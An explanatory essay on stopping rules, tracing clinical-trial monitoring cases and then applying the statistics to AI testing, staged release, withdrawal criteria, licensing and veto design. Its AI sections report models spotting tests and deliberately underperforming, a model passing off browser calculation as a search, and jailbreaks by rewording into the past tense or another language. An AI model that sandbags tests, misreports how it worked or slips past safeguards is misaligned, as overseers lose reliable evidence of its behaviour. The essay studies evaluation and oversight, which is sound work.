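The US Food and Drug Administration regulates most trials of new drugs in the country. Its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) advises that it is usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A false alarm about harm may deprive future patients of a useful drug, but waiting for certainty means giving more volunteers something that is probably hurting them, when they joined on the understanding that someone was monitoring their safety. A false claim of benefit can lead thousands of people outside the trial to take a useless drug.

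There are exceptions. If a drug also seems to prevent deaths, the people monitoring the trial may need a precise estimate of its side effects before they can weigh them against that benefit. And if doctors already prescribe the drug widely, stopping the trial on weak evidence of harm might not change what they prescribe.

### The heart rhythm drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that many doctors trusted. After a heart attack, patients often have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm, and some drugs were known to suppress them. The FDA had approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. The trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths, and it randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced.

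The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they planned to test only for benefit. The monitoring committee had them add a boundary for harm. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving patients flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. They reported that year that, over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

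A simple comparison of those deaths gives a Z of about 3.9. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary applied to harm as well as benefit would have let the trial continue at the first of five looks, where the boundary is 4.56. A third drug stayed in the study, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the second phase also ended early because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but the assumption that this would reduce deaths was false, and monitoring heartbeats could not have shown that.

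### The hormone trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested whether estrogen plus progestin would prevent heart disease in healthy women after menopause. It randomly assigned 16,608 women to take hormones or a placebo and planned to follow them for 8.5 years.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the trials' stop criteria were chosen. Statisticians made up sets of results that the trials might have produced once two-thirds of the data were in, and members of the monitoring committee marked each set "stop", "continue" or "undecided". Their answers showed that they cared mainly about heart disease and breast cancer, and the statisticians built the stopping boundaries around those judgements. The exercise also let members discover their disagreements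 before they had real results to judge.

Under the final plan, the committee would discuss stopping for harm if one of the listed diseases crossed its boundary for harm and a "global index" had a Z-score below −1. The index was based on each woman's first serious event of any listed kind. The plan allowed a 10 percent error rate for harm and 5 percent for benefit.

At the tenth analysis, in spring 2002, the Z statistic for breast cancer was −3.19, well past the boundary of −2.32, and the index was −1.62. Staff repeated the analysis with two more months of data, and the breast cancer statistic was −2.92. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping the trial. The director of the institute running it, who was at the meeting, accepted the recommendation. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years.

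*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that, per 10,000 women per year, the hormone group had eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and seven more cases of heart disease. It also had six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. Total deaths were about the same in both groups. The risk to an individual woman was small, but these were healthy women taking a drug for prevention.

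The criterion worked as written, but the outcome depended on how the designers had chosen to weight cases years earlier. They expected hormones to act slowly, so their test gave little weight to early cases. The weights rose to full value over three years for heart disease and over ten for cancer. Without them, Z for breast cancer would have been −2.05, short of the boundary. The same weights made the heart damage harder to detect because it came early. After another trial of the same hormones reported early heart problems in 1998, the committee asked for unweighted results as well.

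By early 2000 those results suggested that the hormones were causing heart disease and strokes, although no disease had crossed its stopping boundary. The committee had all participants told about the risks that year and again in 2001, but let the trial continue. In *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007), who served on the committee, recall deliberating for several years over what to recommend.

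### When there is no time to look

Stopping boundaries can't protect participants if a drug injures all of them before the first interim analysis. In March 2006, researchers in London gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. They dosed six healthy volunteers in quick succession, using a small fraction of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six soon had a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care, though they survived.

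The European Medicines Agency responded in 2007 with a guideline for such trials, and staggered dosing became a standard precaution. One volunteer gets the drug first, and staff wait before treating the next. If the drug causes a reaction in everyone within hours, this injures one person instead of six. But if it causes a reaction in only one person in ten, the first volunteer will be fine 90 percent of the time, so trials still need a carefully chosen dose. A staged release of an AI model similarly limits how many people an early failure harms, but its first stage can miss less frequent problems.

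The wait is also useless unless staff act on what they learn during it. In Rennes, France, in 2016, a volunteer went to hospital after taking a different experimental drug for several days. The next morning, before anyone knew what was wrong, staff gave the others in the group another dose. The hospitalized volunteer died a week later. The European agency revised its guideline again, and *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* dates the new version to February 2018.

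### The committee that sees the data

In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed that a formal committee monitor each trial's results. They doubted that the people designing and running a trial could judge its early results objectively. Such a group is now called a data monitoring committee.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how these committees should work. The sponsor, usually a drug company or public agency, appoints the members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. The committee for a risky trial may also include an ethicist. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. The FDA concedes that a very strict definition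 of independence would exclude many of the researchers who know most about the subject.

The committee works under a charter that lists the questions it will consider, the recommendations it can make, its timetable, and who may see which data. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and preferably before the first patient enrols.

The committee's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork with the committee. In the closed session, only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis see how the groups compare. The committee then gives the sponsor a recommendation and only the data needed to act on it. Most often, it recommends continuing the trial without changes.

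Keeping interim results from the sponsor protects the trial in two ways. It stops the company from changing the main outcome or the type of patient it recruits, which it might do if it knew its drug was slightly behind. It also lets the company make such changes for good reasons, such as news from another trial, without anyone suspecting it of trying to rescue a bad result.

Some trials label the groups A and B even for the committee, to keep its members neutral. The FDA recommends giving members the real assignments, because the right decision depends on which group is doing worse. The heart rhythm trial's committee at first saw results labeled only with code letters, so it could tell that patients in one group were dying faster but not whether they were taking the drugs.

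The committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. FDA's 2024 draft guidance asks sponsors to tell FDA about every recommendation that concerns safety, which makes it harder for them to quietly ignore one. The draft would replace the 2006 guidance but was still not in effect in July 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) by Advarra, a company that runs such committees. FDA's *newly added guidance documents* lists no final version up to 20 October. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, though FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

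### Why boundaries are guidelines

A committee can ignore a stopping boundary. In its 2006 guidance, FDA calls boundaries "useful guidelines" and expects sponsors to let committees use their judgement. A boundary concerns a single outcome, so it doesn't account for a new side effect that might appear just as a drug crosses the boundary for benefit.

A committee can continue a trial past the boundary for benefit without increasing the chance of a false positive. If it stops for benefit before the boundary, that chance is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5 percent, and the result becomes hard to interpret. A committee can reasonably stop early for harm, because it doesn't need publishable proof that a drug is dangerous to stop giving it to people.

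A second hormone trial in the Women's Health Initiative ended that way. It gave either estrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In November 2003, Z for stroke was −2.54, near the boundary of −2.79, and the global index was neutral because the hormone group had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers. The committee could not agree. As Anderson and colleagues recount, the institute set up another committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart, although the results had not crossed any boundary.

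In the escalation experiments, people used their discretion to continue projects they believed in. Members of monitoring committees have less reason to do this, since they gain nothing from a successful drug. But the estrogen trial also shows a drawback of relying on judgement, because the first group of experts could not settle the question and a second group had to.

### Do early stops exaggerate the benefit?

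The main criticism of stopping trials early for benefit is that it makes drugs look better than they are. A trial's estimate of a drug's effect fluctuates around the true value as data come in, so a rule that stops the trial when the estimate is very high will often stop it when chance has inflated the estimate. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, a protocol for research on the problem, calls this a "random high".

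Dirk Bassler and colleagues published that research in 2010. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not but addressed the same 63 questions. The relative risk in the early-stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. So if a drug cut deaths by 20 percent in the other trials, a typical early-stopped trial would show a cut of about 43 percent. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and it was about as large whether or not the trial had a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined did not show a significant benefit.

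Statisticians accept that trials stopped early for benefit exaggerate the effect on average, but many deny that stopping early distorts the evidence as a whole. Suppose many trials test one drug, and its true effect would produce an average final Z of 2. Investigators check each trial's results once before the end, at the halfway point, and stop the trial if Z is above 2.18, Pocock's boundary for two analyses. About 22 percent of the trials stop, and their estimates average nearly twice the true effect. The other 78 percent include all those with bad luck in the first half, and their estimates average about 14 percent too low. If an analyst pools all the trials, weighting each by its number of patients, the errors cancel exactly in the long run.

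An analyst who discarded the early-stopped trials would therefore underestimate the drug's effect. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, studied this opposite bias with theory and simulations. This bias also affects Bassler's comparison of trials that stopped early because their results were striking with trials that, in some cases, continued because theirs were not.

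The reply is correct about pooled evidence, but it doesn't help much with a decision that rests on one trial. Anyone who approves a drug based on a single trial that stopped early should assume that the true benefit is smaller than reported, and check whether that smaller benefit would still outweigh the side effects. Requiring a minimum number of events before the first interim analysis would also help, since small trials exaggerate the benefit most.

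### Error rates and good decisions

Stopping boundaries provably keep the false positive rate at 5 percent if their assumptions hold. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new drugs work as well as planned and the rest do nothing. With proper boundaries and 90 percent power, researchers will find about 9 of the working drugs and wrongly endorse about 2 of the useless ones, so about a fifth of the endorsements are mistakes. With five uncorrected looks at the data, they will wrongly endorse about 6, and the share of mistakes rises to roughly 40 percent.

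Nobody seems to have run an experiment testing whether committees with formal boundaries make better decisions than equally expert committees without them. The famous cases can't show whether they do. In the heart rhythm trial, 56 deaths against 22 would probably have alarmed any competent committee, with or without a boundary. Also, once a trial stops, nobody learns how it would have ended.

The conventional 5 percent error rate also doesn't depend on how serious the errors would be. Trials of headache pills and cancer drugs normally use the same rate, whereas the break-even probability for releasing an AI model depended on the ratio of benefit to harm. Committees correct for this informally when they treat a boundary as a guideline, so a good decision may depend as much on the members' judgment as on the mathematics.

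One indirect test of a decision to stop a trial is whether other researchers accept it. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* describes a plan to apply this test to 210 trials that stopped early for benefit, by looking for similar trials that began or continued afterwards. Investigators who still assign patients to the old treatment implicitly disagree that the evidence was strong enough to stop. Their trials could show whether the benefit was real, though their disagreement alone would not prove the original committee wrong.

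## Applying stopping rules to tests of AI models

A company testing a model before release has much the same problem as the people running a drug trial. It has limited results, more arrive every day, and it must eventually go ahead or stop. But the meaning of a stopping boundary depends on the trial's design, and tests of AI models share only some of that design.

### What carries over from a trial

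A clinical trial counts an outcome that matters to patients, such as death. Most AI tests count forbidden answers from the model, which come earlier in the chain of events leading to harm. This is closer to counting extra heartbeats than deaths, and the heart rhythm trial showed how misleading such a substitute can be.

Even the count of failures can be unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Since users receive individual responses, they would want to know the share of responses that were harmful.

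Clinical trials recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, but people who test AI models mostly write prompts to provoke a failure. Kaur compared two popular collections of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

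AI tests can make a closer comparison than clinical trials because a company can send identical prompts to the old and new models, whereas a trial has to compare different patients. Without pairing the answers by prompt, the company would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Unlike a placebo, the old model may itself be dangerous, so a new model that is safer than the old one may still be dangerous.

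A clinical trial's boundary for harm stops the trial to protect its participants. A laboratory test of a model normally hurts nobody, so testers can continue after a bad result and usually learn more. The bad result should instead stop the next step, such as a wider release. If the question is whether the model can do something dangerous at all, one confirmed example is enough to show that it can, without any statistics.

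### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p to each of n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. Testers who see no harmful answers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

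AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 174. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. Even at that rate, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day will fail 100 times a day.

The table, based on Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model passes without a single harmful answer.

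| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public collections Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Collections of that size provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. They also contain less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are similar to one another. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

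Requiring a perfect score also fails models that meet the limit. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer per million prompts and the model's true rate is one per three million. Over three million prompts, the model has a 63 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer. To have a 90 percent chance of a perfect score, its true rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. The company could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4.7 million prompts, because the upper bound on the rate would be 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts.

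### Attackers are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that one result does not affect the next and that the chance of failure stays the same. Ordinary use roughly fits these assumptions, but attackers adjust each attempt based on the last and tell others what worked.

A phrase that gets past a model's filters might come up in only one in a billion conversations with ordinary users. A test of three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it. But if one attacker found the phrase and posted it on a forum, ten thousand people could be using it by that evening.

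A company can hire its own attackers, but Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. The strength of the evidence from that trial depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. If it would break 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But if the campaign would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

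In the earlier example with a one percent threshold, the company needed odds of at least 99 to 1 in favour of safety. If it starts from even odds, two failed campaigns of the better kind bring it to only 81 to 1, so it needs a third failed campaign. The three teams must not share notes, and they should not share a blind spot, such as having no chemist.

The company can estimate the 90 percent figure by running the campaign against a model it knows is dangerous, such as a version without safeguards. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

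### Many looks and two kinds of mistake

AI developers look at results far more often than trial investigators do. They save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and test many of them for dozens of kinds of harm. Repeating a test or changing its settings takes little effort.

If a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A company that halted at every alarm would stop many safe models. Retesting a model until it passes can lead to the opposite mistake. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a noisy test, and the company allows five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 67 percent.

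The standard correction for running many tests is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass. A company therefore has to decide first which claim needs proof. Drug regulators presume that a drug does not work until its sponsor shows otherwise. Similarly, a company can presume that an AI model fails more often than it is willing to accept until tests show otherwise. A team that presumes the model is safe and looks for statistically significant evidence of danger can get almost any model through by running a small test.

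Unlike a drug, an AI model usually changes between tests, because the developer retrains it after a failure, perhaps on prompts similar to those in the test. If the model then passes, this may show only that it has learned to refuse that wording. Attackers have got around refusals by putting a question in the past tense or in another language. It helps to hide some test prompts from the people training the model.

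### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Trial boundaries restrict when investigators may look at the data. Newer "anytime-valid" methods let a team check after every result and stop for any reason. They use an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Reaching 20 at any point is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

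Suppose a company presumes that at least 5 percent of attacks, drawn at random from a large pool, get past its filters. It bets that the true figure is 1 percent. Each blocked attack multiplies the e-value by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the filters block everything, the e-value passes 20 after 73 attacks. If one attack succeeds, the team needs 113 in total. A test with a fixed sample and a single look at the end would need only 59 attacks, all blocked, so the freedom to stop at any time requires 14 more. If the filters do let through 5 percent of attacks, the e-value has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the team tests.

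This works only if the team keeps one running total. If it discards a bad run and starts again from 1, it gives itself another 5 percent chance of a wrong pass. A retrained model does need a fresh start, which the company can allow for by requiring an e-value of 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on. The chances of a wrong pass are then at most 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, and never add up to more than 5 percent. Each new version has to block about 17 more attacks than the one before.

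Researchers have only very recently begun using these methods on AI models. In April 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* still described them as untried for assessing governance evidence. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply them to benchmarks, so that testers can stop once their estimate of a model's score is accurate enough. Hsu and Shekhar also tried choosing the most informative questions, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

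In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let testers choose each case based on earlier results. In their simulations, a tester who already knew a model's weak spot could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. They also prove that a tester can validly declare a failure at any time, but can't validly declare a pass with any useful reliability before using up a testing budget fixed in advance. Even then, the pass applies only to that tester's strategy. Less capable testers in the simulations often passed models that had a real weakness.

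*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures that nobody has listed. Its method is based on the idea that if new kinds of failure keep turning up, many more probably remain. The same idea is used to estimate how many animal species remain undiscovered. The researchers sorted the failures in about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents into 538 kinds. On average, their method needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 percent. Using an AI model to label most sessions cut the number that needed careful labelling to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

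Ten percent is a lenient target, since one session in ten could still bring a surprise. The method can adjust for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only if the company knows what the differences are, which it rarely does for beta testers. The method also counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. Li and colleagues accept that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

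### The same model with a larger budget

Unlike a drug, which doesn't become stronger after its trial, an unchanged AI model can do more after testing if people find better prompts, connect it to new tools or pay for more computing. Testers trying to elicit a model's abilities are also more likely to underestimate them than overestimate them, because they can easily miss an ability the model has but can hardly bring out one it lacks.

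The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. It varied how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) each model could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent. Getting these gains took no special skill from the person running the model, and they showed no sign of levelling off. Suppose a company's stop criterion was an average of 20 completed steps. A model that averaged 14 steps with the smaller limit would not trigger it, but the same model might average 22 with the larger limit.

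Testers also apply a stopping rule when they cut off a run, and this makes models look less capable than they are. In later work on several kinds of task, AISI found that tests with fixed limits underestimate newer models most, so they also hide some of the progress from one model to the next.

A company could test its model at several computing limits, including the most an attacker could plausibly afford, and apply its stop criterion to the results at the largest limit. It could also add a buffer for later gains in capability, as Anthropic's policy once did. But attackers can afford more computing as it gets cheaper, so a passing result should have an expiry date.

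### When a model recognises a test

In a good drug trial, doctors and patients don't know who is getting the drug, because their expectations could affect the results. AI testers also have to worry that the model itself, unlike a drug, could recognize the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100 percent of the time and real conversations as tests 5.4 percent of the time.

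A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but models have shown that they can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Adding more prompts does little to solve this. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of test prompts and always behaves well when it does. Only 30,000 of three million clean results would then be informative, and they would bound the failure rate at one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. If the model recognised every test, the results would not bound the failure rate at all.

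OpenAI's remedy is to take recent real conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write one. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and compared the forecasts with its behavior after release. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

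The forecasts were somewhat better than ones based on deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, they were no better than assuming each problem would be as common as with the previous model. They did better on large changes, where a decision-maker would most want a warning. Across several releases, when a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time.

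The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also lack requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

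### Releasing in stages

Developers normally test a new drug first on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred patients, and then in a large trial against a comparison group. A staged release of an AI model follows the same logic, but the stages differ in who uses the model as well as in how many people do.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Damage during long, real tasks | Misuse, since few staff want to attack the model |
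| Selected customers | Common failures in unfamiliar work | Attacks by people the company would never select |
| A random 1% of the public | Less common failures and the first real attacks | Rare failures, and attackers who don't yet have access |
| Everyone | Rare failures and slow ones | Harm that leaves no trace on the company's servers |

Suppose 2,000 selected customers hold 50 conversations each, and the company sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 33,000 conversations. If monitoring would catch only half the failures, the bound rises to about one in 17,000. Neither figure measures the risk of misuse, because the company chose customers it trusted.

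The company can run the public stage as a randomised trial by giving the new model to users picked at random and keeping the others on the old one. It can then compare how often the two groups' conversations lead to confirmed harm. If people volunteer instead, differences between the groups may reflect who volunteered. Unlike participants in a drug trial, the victim of a scam written with the new model never agreed to take part.

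Every stage needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of conversations. Even with a million participants, a one-week stage can't reveal an attack that takes three weeks to prepare.

### When to withdraw a model

After each stage, the company can keep using e-values to test whether failures have become more common than it expected. Because acting on signs of harm requires less evidence than concluding there is a benefit, it could act when the e-value reaches 10 instead of 20. It would then accept up to a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

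For the gravest failures, waiting for a rate to rise would be far too slow. A company could write in advance that it will restrict or withdraw the model if any of these happens:

- An outside laboratory confirms a dangerous ability that the company's tests had found to be absent.
- A way around the safeguards against weapons questions still works 48 hours after the company learns of it.
- Nobody has read the serious monitoring alerts for 12 hours.
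- The model causes serious damage outside the company, and staff can't rule out a repetition.

The first condition should apply even if nobody has been hurt, because the discovery removes part of the evidence that justified the release. The third condition concerns the company rather than the model. If the company approved a release that depends on monitoring and the monitoring later stops, the release is no longer the one it approved.

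Withdrawal is much easier if the company keeps the previous model running and has practised switching users back. Otherwise customers will rebuild their products around the new model, and withdrawing it will get harder every week.

Stopping rules don't work after a company publishes a model's weights, because it can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. Hosting the model for a few months first would reveal some failures, but the hosted model runs behind filters and monitoring that anyone with the weights can leave out. A lack of misuse during hosting is therefore weak evidence that the published model won't be misused. The company could test this more directly by giving outside experts the weights under contract and having them try to train away the model's refusals. It has to do this before publication, while it can still decide not to publish.

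### Licensing models like drugs

Some people want governments to approve AI systems the way they approve drugs. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for an agency to license the most capable models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the FDA's before wide release.

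A licence would require a company to persuade an outside agency, which could count harm to strangers in full when setting the acceptable risk. The agency could also make companies register each test before running it and report every result, which would make it harder for them to retest a model until it passes. Companies voluntarily report much less than this. In nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

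In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell identify several problems with licensing AI models the way drugs are licensed. The regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond users, and many firms contribute to the finished system. A drug licence covers a stated use at a stated dose, and Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards also start from a product's intended use. But what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine it with. Developers also update their models far more often than drug companies change a molecule, so an agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

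Licensing could also delay useful models. Large companies could afford the process more easily than small ones, and a national agency would have little power over weights published abroad.

The lack of good tests may be a bigger obstacle. An agency can't sensibly demand proof that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million if nobody knows how to produce it. It would have to refuse every powerful model or approve some on weaker evidence, in which case the public might trust the licence too much. Kaur draws a useful lesson from medicine. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, regulators still relied on trials but came to accept only claims in proportion to each trial's statistical power.

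An AI agency could likewise license a model's release one stage at a time, allowing perhaps 10,000 users until the results justified more. This would work well for failures that show up while they are still small. It would protect much less against a model that could cause a catastrophe when used by just one of the first 10,000 people.

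## Choosing who can stop a release

A stopping rule works only if someone with the authority to stop a release sees the evidence and acts on it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the engineers who best understood the danger had no authority to stop the launch.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal them. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, the engineers held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Thiokol recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far. Hot gas had leaked past a seal during that launch.

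The NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer privately. During the break, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. The next morning a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

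That June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers reported that the decision to launch was flawed. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that Thiokol had to prove beyond doubt that its hardware was not. The commission criticized NASA for treating Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the same way. Rockwell warned on the morning of the launch that ice on the pad was an unknown danger, but NASA went ahead.

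The burden of proof mattered so much because the evidence presented that night was weak, and whoever has to prove their case loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the NASA managers could reasonably say that the link with cold was unproven.

The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, whereas the commission looked at all the earlier flights. It found damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on all three colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven with damage is only about 2 percent. (The commission chose the 61°F dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.)

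The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the teleconference or Thiokol's first recommendation. The commission blamed this partly on Marshall's habit of trying to solve serious problems internally.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, whereas the commission had concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. For years, engineers at both organisations, including some who objected that night, had examined O-ring damage and formally accepted it as tolerable. Each safe flight made the next piece of damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's managers were questioning a technical argument in their usual way. The joint had passed its reviews, and Thiokol was proposing a new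 temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

If the commission was right, a company should protect people who object and make sure their objections reach the top. This may not be enough if Vaughan was right, because everyone up to the top may have come to accept the same danger. The company would then also need limits written before the first exception, and a reviewer who took no part in the earlier decisions. A sensible company would do all of this, since both explanations can be partly true. But reforms can fade, as they did at NASA, which strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had again made engineers prove that a situation was unsafe.

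### OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training put the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the steps. The team writes a safety case covering the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring. Another team member then looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, any one of whom can veto the run.

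Whoever writes a dissent report is a kind of devil's advocate, and in the experiments described earlier, assigned critics were less useful than people who really disagreed. OpenAI could reduce this problem by assigning the report to someone who already has doubts about the run. Requiring the training team to respond also helps, because the team then can't ignore the objections.

The guidelines also call for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, so nobody has to argue for stopping. The company should also be ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

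Giving each reviewer a veto stops more dangerous plans than a majority vote, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 70 percent of dangerous plans and 10 percent of safe ones. If each has a veto, they will block about 97 percent of dangerous plans and 27 percent of safe ones, compared with 78 percent and 3 percent under a majority vote.

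| Rule | Dangerous plans stopped | Safe plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must object | 78.4% | 2.8% |

If a failure is 99 times as bad as needlessly stopping a safe plan, separate vetoes are better when more than about 1.3 percent of plans are dangerous. If a needless stop only delays a plan and loses a tenth of its benefit, that threshold falls to about 0.13 percent.

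Reviewers who work together rarely judge independently. If three reviewers would each stop 70 percent of dangerous plans but always agreed, their vetoes together would stop no more than one reviewer's would. Two of the leaders named in OpenAI's guidelines have research roles and may share the training team's hopes for the model. Giving a position a veto can also change who gets the job, since a company may prefer someone unlikely to use it. In that case, a sharp critic could be more useful than the person holding the veto, even without the power to stop a release.

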